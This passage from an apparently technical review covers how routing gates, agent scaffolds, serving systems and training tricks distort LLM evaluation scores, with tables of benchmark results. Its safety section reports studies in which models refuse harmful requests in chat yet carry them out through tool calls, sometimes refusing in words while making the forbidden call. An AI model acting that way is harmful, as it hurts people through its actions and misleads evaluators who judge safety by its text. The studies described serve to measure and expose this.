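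Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by an average of 0.22 points, and the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the top methods looks up similar questions and picks the model that did best on them. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) likewise found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. A new router that beats one fixed model may therefore be doing no more than this kind of lookup.

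The oracle can still help a team decide whether a router is worth trying, because a small gap between the oracle and the best single model is a good reason not to build one. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) describes a pilot in which the rule, fixed before the results were scored, was to build a router only if the oracle beat the best single model by at least 5 points. The oracle solved 274 of 294 items and the best model 245, a gap of 9.9 points, so the pool passed. But a large gap is a weak reason to build a router. If one recovered the same share of this gap as in Shihab and colleagues' tests, it would gain only about 1 point.

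### When the gate's test differs from its use

A threshold chosen on the test questions, like a prompt chosen that way, will look better than it is. Kamiński and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.5 in advance. If they had picked the best one from their test results instead, Qwen's score would have been 1.4 points higher and Granite's 2.3. Choosing the baseline on the test questions causes a similar problem. On ARC-Challenge, Shihab and colleagues' ordinary 95% interval for the oracle gap ran from 6.6 to 13.6 points. Accounting for having picked the best of eight models on the same questions widened it to 1.6 to 18.1. Their control for routers is to choose the baseline, thresholds and router settings on one half of the questions and run the final test once on the other half.

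Setting the threshold on separate questions isn't enough if they differ too much from those in use. For two of their models, Kamiński and colleagues tested the single-question gate's threshold on subjects the probe had not been trained on. The gate refused 94–99% of the maths questions and none of the reading questions from SQuAD, although the probe still ranked questions better than chance in most sets. Across all four models, a one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when unsure beat the gate by 5 to 9 points. A builder should therefore set the threshold on a sample from the product, and an evaluator should report how often the gate refuses each kind of task.

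Some gates use information that would be unavailable in a product. The position gate has the best results of any gate in the muffin study, but it needs to know how many pieces of information the user's script contains, and real users have no script. Choosing a route through a model's layers by checking which route gives the correct answer has the same flaw. Evaluators can control for this by listing when each input to the gate becomes available, then rerunning the gate with only the inputs that existed before the decision. Correct answers can still be used as training labels. Zhang and colleagues used them to label when their agent should have continued, but G-STEP's inputs describe only the agent's work so far, and the test questions were separate from the training questions.

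Help during training can also make a model look more able than it is. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a gate that offers help only when every attempt at a task has failed. A second copy of the model, which can see the grading criteria, then corrects the faulty steps, and a third checks that the corrections don't reveal hidden information. Success after these corrections is weak evidence of what the agent can do alone, so the researchers measured success separately before and after them. The unaided rate also rose during training. On a navigation test without help, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 57.3% of attempts, compared with 35.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 22.7% before training. When the researchers removed the check for leaked information, success fell to 26.0%, so the corrections were useful only when the agent could have worked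 them out itself.

Finally, a gate's benefit depends on the share of hard questions. Lu and colleagues call a question hard if no more than about a third of the models answer it correctly. On RouterBench, 13.2% of the questions were hard, and on those the routers trailed the oracle by an average of 51.5 points, compared with 4.6 on the rest. The overall shortfall was

0.132 × 51.5 + 0.868 × 4.6 = 10.8 points.

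If a product received twice the share of hard questions, the same routers would trail by 17.0 points. Evaluators should therefore report coverage and accuracy separately for easy and hard questions, then weight them by the mix expected in use. They should use models outside the comparison to determine which questions are hard. Otherwise, a question could count as easy merely because the tuned model had learned to answer it.

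## Tools, agent software and serving systems

An agent works in many small steps, such as requesting a file or web page, reading the result, and choosing what to do next. The software that makes this possible is called an agent scaffold, or often a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives it the jobs of choosing what the model sees, carrying out the model's actions, and deciding when the run ends. The scaffold used in deployment can do each of these jobs differently from the one used in training. The serving system, which runs the model and passes text in and out, can add further differences.

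### What a scaffold adds to the input

When a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, the scaffold (the software that runs the agent) gives the model descriptions of the available tools before the request. After every action, the scaffold also determines what output the model sees.

| Part of the scaffold | How two scaffolds may differ | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and arguments | One has a file editor with named fields, the other only a command line | The model calls a tool that doesn't exist |
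| Error messages | One explains what was wrong with a call, the other reports only a failure | The model repeats the mistake |
| History trimming | One drops the oldest tool results, the other summarizes them | The model loses a fact it needs |
| Retries | One returns a malformed call for correction, the other ends the run | A small formatting slip costs the whole task |
| Stopping rule | One waits for a "submit" command, the other stops at the first reply without a tool call | The run ends too early or too late |

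*Orchard* (2026) collected runs from larger models to train a smaller one, and found that even a model as strong as Qwen3.5-397B occasionally called tools that its scaffold, OpenHands, did not offer. It excluded those runs so that the smaller model would not learn to do the same.

### Training in one scaffold and testing in another

Most public training data for coding agents comes from runs in OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared four fine-tuned models with their starting models in four scaffolds, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The table gives the percentage of issues solved, with the gain over the starting model in brackets.

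| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, starting model | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, starting model | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
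| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

Nebius, which trained in OpenHands, gained more there, as expected, than in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that offers only a command line (24.5 points versus 6.4). SWE-Lego also trained in OpenHands, but its largest gain is in mini-swe-agent. It lost points in OpenCode because it writes tool calls in a form that OpenCode's parser can't read, so most of its runs there contained no action. The 8.4% therefore doesn't measure how well SWE-Lego fixes bugs.

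Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds, because the starting models' scores vary less. They do vary less in points, but the starting model Qwen3-32B loses nearly three quarters of its score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, while the fine-tuned SERA loses about half. Some of the drop probably comes from mini-swe-agent being harder for any model to use. The comparison also mixes test conditions, because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from their makers, while most of the other scores come from the new runs.

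Thangarajah and colleagues then recorded 576 successful runs by GLM-4.7 in Claude Code and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on them. They tested the fine-tuned model with and without an extra turn in which it first writes its own plan.

| Scaffold | Before, no plan (%) | After, no plan (%) | Gain | Before, own plan (%) | After, own plan (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 | 48.2 | 55.8 | 7.6 |
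| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | 1.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | 3.8 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 5.2 |

When neither model has a plan, the trained model scores 10.0 points higher than the untrained one in the training scaffold and 1.6 points higher in OpenCode. On 500 issues, 1.6 points is eight issues, which could easily be chance. *DCAS* emphasizes larger gains of 13.0, 3.4 and 7.0 points, but these compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. The paper also reports that the trained model scores 57.2% in a newer version of Claude Code, 14.4 points above the untrained model. The untrained model ran only in the older version, so the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of the update.

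Testing in a single unfamiliar scaffold can also mislead. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev with the model it was built from. KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code, where its makers report their results, and 4.2 points higher in OpenCode, but 0.4 points lower in the OpenHands SDK. An evaluator who used only the OpenHands SDK would conclude that the training had not helped.

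Du and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model in each of these three scaffolds with reinforcement learning, which raised scores by 5.8 to 9.4 points. They tested each copy in the scaffold it was trained in, so the results don't show whether the gains carry over to other scaffolds. They also report each copy's best score from repeated tests on SWE-bench Verified during training, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

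The scaffold can determine whether a trained model beats the untrained one. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), models had to write a missing method for Django, a web framework. SWE-agent-LM-32B, trained on runs in the SWE-agent scaffold, beat the untrained model inside that scaffold but not outside it. It scored 39.6% with ten steps in the scaffold, 63.5% with 75 steps, and 66.6% with no scaffold. The 7B version did much worse without the scaffold on the same task, scoring 5.9% compared with 24.5% with ten steps in it.

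Evidence is mixed on whether training on more varied data helps models transfer between scaffolds. Nex-N1 was trained on several formats and still did poorly in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model transfers well across eight configurations from six scaffold families, and credits the variety of tools and formats in its training data. This is DeepSeek's assessment of its own model, and the report doesn't compare it with a version trained on less varied data.

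### Comparing models or model-scaffold pairs

Leaderboards often name only the model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper contrasts such differences with the 2 to 4 points that researchers often present as a meaningful advance. If one team tests its model in Claude Code and another tests its model in the standardized scaffold, the models' ranking may reflect the difference in scaffolds.

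*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled test. It ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web searches and reading files, with three attempts per question. One scaffold uses the ReAct design, which alternates between reasoning and acting. Another writes a plan first, and the third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

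For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 14 points if failed runs count as wrong and 28 if runs affected by a known software fault are left out. The fault mainly affected the two more structured scaffolds, where about a fifth of Opus's runs failed. Neither figure is clearly right, since the affected runs may not be a random sample. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

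Chance accounts for part of these gaps. If the three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the average gap would be about 5 points. The 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 could therefore be mostly noise.

Other tests found much smaller effects. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with METR's own Triframe, both running GPT-5. Triframe generates several possible actions and carries out the highest rated. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

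METR had checked for obvious sources of unfairness. It added a display of remaining tokens to the two commercial scaffolds, re-scored correct answers that its software had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks, and found that giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely helped. Some mismatch remained because Codex is built for conversation with a person, and GPT-5 often finished by offering further help to a nonexistent user. METR also notes that GPT-5-Codex, a version trained for coding, might have used Codex better.

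In two sets of tests, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three newer models kept the same ranking in Claude Code, OpenCode and their makers' own scaffolds. Best-of-three scores differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and three-attempt averages by up to 0.055. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a test in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same scaffold.

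These findings are compatible. Mature coding scaffolds offer similar tools, and a strong model can usually work with any of them. Large gaps seem more likely when a scaffold lacks a useful tool, has a parser that can't read the model's calls, or supports a small model that can't organize the work itself. Some models also work better with particular scaffolds. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks, choosing a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks beat choosing one scaffold for all models. On separate tasks, the per-model choices still led to more fully solved tasks in all 20 repetitions.

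Scaffolds with similar pass rates can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points across scaffolds, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### When the same text becomes different tokens

After each step an agent takes, the serving system usually decodes the model's tokens into text, and the scaffold stores the text. For the next step, the software encodes the whole conversation into tokens again. As Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains, several token sequences can decode to the same text, so the new tokens may differ from the ones the model produced.

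vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of a widely used serving program, gives three causes:

- A model may write "HAVING" as H + AVING, while the tokenizer later splits it into HAV + ING.
- Software turns a tool call into a data object and back into text, which can change the spacing or even repair invalid JSON.
- The training and serving programs may use slightly different chat templates.

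An unusual split of one word into tokens is probably tolerable in a product, but in reinforcement learning, re-encoding the text can make the update adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never generated. Training can also reward malformed JSON if the parser silently corrects errors such as a missing bracket. The model may then keep making the mistake and fail in a product with a stricter parser.

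The remedy is to save the token IDs when the model generates them. LMSYS (2026), the group behind another serving system, uses the term "token-in, token-out" for the principle that training should use exactly the tokens the model received and generated. In one set of Claude Code runs, Du and colleagues found 222 apparent mismatches between recorded and returned tool calls. They resolved 207 by matching each call's ID instead of its text, which showed that software had only rewritten the arguments. A shared rendering function would not have prevented these mismatches, because the scaffold changed the message before the function received it.

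The saved history can also lose whole passages. A reasoning model typically returns its reasoning separately from its visible reply. If the scaffold saves only the reply, the model sees at the next step that it searched a certain file but not why, and it may repeat the search or abandon a sound plan. Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that its service now checks that developers send earlier reasoning back, and enforces the recommended decoding settings. The company traced many odd benchmark results to wrong settings, but gives no figure for the harm done by missing reasoning.

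### One set of weights, many providers

The same open model can behave quite differently depending on which company serves it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2 on vLLM with about 4,000 requests. The first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service on the same test.

The engineer found three faults:

1. **A missing marker.** vLLM ignored a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
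2. **A garbled history.** When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The chat template expected plain text, so it printed the list's code into the prompt.
3. **A strict parser.** Kimi's tool calls should have IDs such as `functions.search:2`. If the history contained IDs in another style, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote `search:2`. The parser looked for a full stop, found none, and threw away the whole call.

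To find the first fault, the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent the finished text to a simpler endpoint. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM applied the template. After the Kimi team corrected its template files, valid calls rose to 1,007 (the post also gives 971) with no change to the weights. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service blocks these by restricting which tokens the model can generate, and vLLM did not yet have that safeguard.

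Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares providers on 4,000 such requests. These are some of its results for one version of Kimi K2 on 15 November 2025:

| Provider | Tool calls | Valid calls | Valid (%) | Agreement with Moonshot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100.0 | reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100.0 | at least 80 |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0 | at least 80 |
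| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0 | at least 80 |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100.0 | 69.5 |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5 | 50.6 |

The last column measures whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. If precision is the share of its calls that Moonshot's model also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that it made too, then

agreement = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

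Because replies are partly random, repeated runs on Moonshot's service matched only 84% of the time on average, so the company accepts anything above 80%. Groq's row shows why both measures are needed. Every call was valid, but the model called tools on noticeably different requests than it did on Moonshot's service, so the serving system had in effect changed the model's decision gate.

Moonshot competes with these providers and uses its own service as the standard, but it publishes the test program and half of the requests, so others can check the results. A provider's results can also differ between models. DeepInfra had no invalid calls in this test, but on the same day 13% of its calls were invalid for another model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

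Small error rates can have a large effect over a long task. Suppose that 76% of calls are valid, errors are independent, and the task needs ten calls. If one invalid call ends the run, only 0.76¹⁰, or 6%, of runs complete all ten. If the scaffold allows one retry per call, (1 − 0.24²)¹⁰, or 55%, do. Two teams using the same weights and provider could therefore get very different scores because their retry rules differ.

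### Safety in chat and in agent tasks

Most safety tests use plain conversation, so their results can also change when the model runs in a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds for bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score across models and tests by 0.8 points. The third, which divides a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

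Dividing the question often removed the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered an open question. That change alone can affect scores a lot. On identical sycophancy questions, open answers scored 19.6 points higher than multiple-choice answers, but different programs scored the two formats, so the gap reflects the test method as well as the models. The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

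These tests measure what a model writes, but an agent can also do harm through its actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) presented each harmful request in three versions, one as ordinary chat and two with tools available. The models refused 44% to 76% of the chat requests but often failed to refuse the same requests when they had tools. Safety training mostly works on text, so a model may learn to write a refusal without learning to withhold a tool call.

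To test this explanation, the researchers measured a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal and restored it to the level it has when the model has no tools. In most models, this prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls, usually because the model made no call instead of a safer one. A weakened refusal signal is therefore only part of the cause.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that a model can refuse in words while making the forbidden tool call. A program that reads only the text would count such a run as safe. Developers who judge safety training by chat refusals can therefore report an improvement that users of the agent never get. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates unsafe advice, unsafe calls that a safeguard blocked, and unsafe changes that took effect. Evaluators should record all three and test both the old and new models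 with the deployed tools.

### Checking the scaffold and the serving system

The first step is to log the exact token IDs that reach the model at every step, along with its output tokens and the tool calls the parser extracted. vLLM can return the IDs on request. The log should include long runs with failed calls and trimmed history, because a short conversation may never trigger these faults.

An evaluator can then replay the logged conversations through both systems, such as training and deployment or two providers. The first point at which they differ shows where to look:

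| First difference | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The messages | The scaffold trimmed, rewrote or dropped part of the history |
| Same messages, different input tokens | The chat template or tokenizer |
| Same input tokens, different output probabilities | Decoding settings, rounding or a serving fault |
| Same output tokens, different tool calls | The parser |

Some commercial services return neither tokens nor probabilities. An evaluator can still compare them using Moonshot's method, which sends the same requests to each service and repeats them on one service to measure random variation. Replaying requests this way tests only the next step from a fixed history. Full runs are still necessary because one different tool call in a live run can change every later step.

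Both the original and the fine-tuned model should also run in at least one scaffold that neither used in training. A minimal one such as mini-swe-agent works well because it has few conventions to learn. Before comparing scores, the evaluator should count the runs with no readable action, since these point to a format problem like SWE-Lego's. *MedicalHarness* keeps the tasks, weights, serving system, context window, time limit and random seeds fixed when it changes scaffolds. The evaluator should also run each model-scaffold pair several times. *What Does a Harness Buy?* notes that earlier comparisons ran each pair only once or twice, while *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses four repetitions.

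Every change to a prompt, tool, parser or provider requires a new test, even if the product keeps its name. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. Older models had needed some of the deleted rules, for example to stop them from writing incorrect code comments. A baseline score from before such a change is no longer a fair comparison, so the evaluator has to rerun the old model in the new version of the software, and also in the original version if that suits the model better.

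## Investigating a suspicious gain

A fine-tuned model's gain sometimes looks too large for the training behind it, such as 20 points from a short run on a few thousand questions. Five tests help explain such a gain. Tuning the baseline's prompt, testing each model with the other's interface and re-scoring the replies are among the first to run, because they need only the existing weights and some extra replies.

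| Test | What it requires | Result that counts against the gain | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the raw inputs and replies | An hour or two | One model had a wrong template, a tighter length cap or different settings | Both models received what the evaluator intended |
| Repeat the evaluation | About ten runs of each model | New random seeds move the score as much as training did | The gain is several times its standard error |
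| Train on a placebo reward | The training code and at least one more run | A reward that ignores correctness gives much of the same gain | Only informative rewards help |
| Give both models the same practice | A short training run for each model | The baseline catches up | The trained model keeps its lead |
| Look for the new answers in the baseline | Up to hundreds of replies per question | The baseline already found them in some of its attempts | The trained model finds answers that the baseline never did |

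The order of the tests is approximate. With a small test set, the last test can take less work than a placebo run, and an outside evaluator who has only the released weights can't run a placebo. If one test explains half of a gain, the remaining tests are still worth running.

### Read what the models received

The evaluator should print about 20 complete inputs and replies from each model, along with the decoding settings and the reason each reply ended, and read them side by side. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) lists the settings that developers of 21 open reasoning models used to test them on AIME 2024. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs from 1 to 64. The difference between two of these published scores therefore often reflects different settings as well as different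 weights.

A suspiciously low score needs the same attention. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a study of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, Jia and Mu (2026) measured 38.5% on GSM8K for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, while public results for the model are about 85%. The prompt seemed the likely cause, so they tried three on 100 questions: their own, the bare question in the model's chat template, and the format that DeepSeek recommends. Accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, which is too large to rank the three prompts but small enough to rule out the prompt as the reason for a gap of more than 40 points.

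Jia and Mu attribute the gap to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, whereas the public results used a temperature of 0.6. They didn't vary the temperature, so this is a guess, and temperature may not explain the whole gap. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models, including this one, at temperatures from 0 to 1 on three other maths benchmarks, and scores changed by at most about 15 points. The next checks are the length cap and the answer extractor.

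### Compare the gain with the noise

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth about 3.3 points, and a 10-point gain means three more problems solved. The set of problems a model solves also changes from run to run.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. (Those in their main results are mostly between 2 and 8 points on AIME 2024, so the larger figures may describe the whole spread between runs.) For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the standard deviation over ten runs was 4.8 points. The difference between two single runs of that model then has a standard deviation of

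√2 × 4.8 = 6.8 points,

or about two problems. An evaluator who ran the same model twice could easily report a gain of this size.

Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error of the model's score to 4.8 ÷ √10, or 1.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. More runs reduce the random variation from the model's replies but not from the choice of questions, because the exam still has only 30 problems. Adding a second exam, such as AIME 2025, helps reduce the variation from question choice.

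They re-tested many published models in this way, with settings tuned for each one. The table shows each model's change from its starting model, in points.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +2.6 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
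| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the re-test, Open-RS2's gain on AIME 2024 was smaller than its standard error of 2.9 points. DeepScaleR's gain was about three times its standard error, and Hochlehnert and colleagues call it the only reinforcement-learning recipe on this starting model with robust improvements. That seems a little unfair to FastCuRL, which had a higher average than DeepScaleR on three of their six benchmarks.

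Several gains survived this test easily. Open Reasoner Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from a base model, and OpenThinker, trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, improved by more than 10 points on all three benchmarks. Oat-Zero gained a lot on MATH-500 and nothing on AIME 2025, which could mean that it overfit to older exams or that AIME 2025 is harder. A gain that survives is repeatable, but it could still come from a wrong template, since that effect is repeatable too.

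Scores also vary with hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters, and its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points even after averaging over seeds. Both models should therefore run on the same machines with the same software. The simplest way to estimate the noise of a whole set-up is to repeat it unchanged. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) did this before measuring the effect of any setting. On GPQA Diamond, four pairs of identical evaluations, each averaged over several runs, differed by 0.1 to 0.7 points, so an effect smaller than that needs no explanation beyond noise.

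### Train a copy on a placebo reward

A placebo run repeats the training with the same data, number of steps and other settings, but with a reward that contains no information about correct answers. If the resulting model improves almost as much as the original, most of the gain didn't require a reward based on correct answers.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known placebo controls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

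| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding the model only for including a boxed answer gave about half the gain of true rewards. An earlier draft put the gain from this box reward at 16.4 points. All five gains are measured from a baseline that Chandak and colleagues criticized as too low, but the comparison between rewards doesn't depend on that baseline.

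A coin-flip reward can improve a model even though its upward and downward pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues favor an explanation based on a safety limit in GRPO that stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, commonly 20%, in one round of updates. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit never blocks an upward push. It does block downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. Random pushes therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. When the researchers removed the limit, the steady improvement disappeared, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

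In this model, one of the likely habits happened to be useful. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its replies, although it had no way to run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) After training on coin flips, up to 95.6% of its replies contained code. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the new mix would score

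0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%,

which accounts for about 10 of the 21.4 points. Starting every reply with a sentence that announced a solution in Python raised the untrained model to 64.4% with no training at all.

The gain from the box reward also depended on the model's habit of using Python. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in replies without Python, the gain disappeared. Better formatting therefore couldn't explain all of the original 13.8-point gain, though an evaluator might have assumed it did. A placebo can show that a gain doesn't need correct answers, but an evaluator has to examine the model's replies to find out what it learned instead.

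Correct rewards still gave a gain when replies with Python received no reward. They also changed the model differently over time, with its use of code rising at first and then falling as it got better at reasoning in words. Subtracting the coin-flip gain from 29.1 would therefore not isolate what the model learned from the correct answers.

#### Other model families

The same placebos mostly left Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made them worse. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared model families and kinds of task in *Mirage or Method?* and found that such surprising results arise only where the base model already solves the task within several attempts. On tasks that were harder for the model, ordinary reinforcement learning still worked but the odd variants didn't. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that random rewards mainly change how concentrated a model's probabilities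 are and can't replace an informative reward.

Memorization may also explain Qwen's gains. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the unreliable results to test questions in the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the placebo gains to memorization shortcuts inside Qwen models, but it counts a question as leaked whenever the model's answer changed from wrong to right during training, which would include questions the model had actually learned to solve.

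The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends placebo runs as a standard control, along with tests on several model families. The placebo run can often be short, since most of the placebo gains on Qwen2.5-Math appeared within 50 steps, although coin-flip rewards took longer on the smaller model. The evaluator should choose a placebo reward that isolates the suspected cause of the gain. For example, if the evaluator suspects format learning, the reward should depend on the format alone.

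#### A case that cleared format and memorization

Some gains pass checks of this kind. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks. A language model set the reward by checking the instructions for any failure serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. All three trained models gained more than 10 points on a benchmark of 7,000 procedures, with no systematic losses on 12 standard tests.

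The researchers tested whether format or memorization could explain the benchmark scores. They applied the same training to base models at different stages, and the better base models were consistently better afterward. If the benchmark had mainly rewarded a format that reinforcement learning can teach to any model, the choice of base model should have mattered much less. To test memorization, they put a large amount of benchmark material into a 7B model's training data, which raised its score by only about 3 points.

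The memorization check is the more direct of the two. The first check shows that the benchmark measures more than format, but it doesn't fully explain the gain, because the better base models would also stay ahead if format added the same amount at every stage. The reward and the benchmark also use the same scoring method, so the models may have learned some of the judge's preferences. The judge agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time.

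### Give both models the same practice

A fine-tuned model has usually been trained on something close to the test, while its baseline hasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first posted in 2024. The term covers any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training. This isn't cheating, as training on the test questions themselves would be, but it distorts comparisons.

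One remedy, now called train-before-test, gives every model the same task-specific training before the evaluation. On MMLU, newer models had seemed to score higher than older ones with the same amount of pretraining. After the adjustment, both groups followed the same curve, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

The difficulty lies in choosing the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They therefore developed a method that needs only one labelled example:

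1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the task and the answer format.
2. It then answers the benchmark questions 32 times each. The most common answer serves as the label, and replies that match it earn a reward.

The second step uses the test questions but not their answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves, and the scores were nearly equal.

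They then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models that other groups had fine-tuned from it. In the published figures, the fine-tuned models led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, kept its lead even under a cap of 3,072 tokens.

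The same test applies to the Llama model whose 0.6% baseline looked doubtful earlier. The published gain from reinforcement learning was 49.4 points on MATH-500. After both models had the same practice, the base model scored 40.52% and the trained one 46.27%, a gain of 5.75 points. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from the original paper and the second from a new set-up in which even the trained model did slightly worse. Still, the base model almost certainly wasn't 49 points worse at maths, since a single labelled example was enough to raise its score from 0.6% to 40%.

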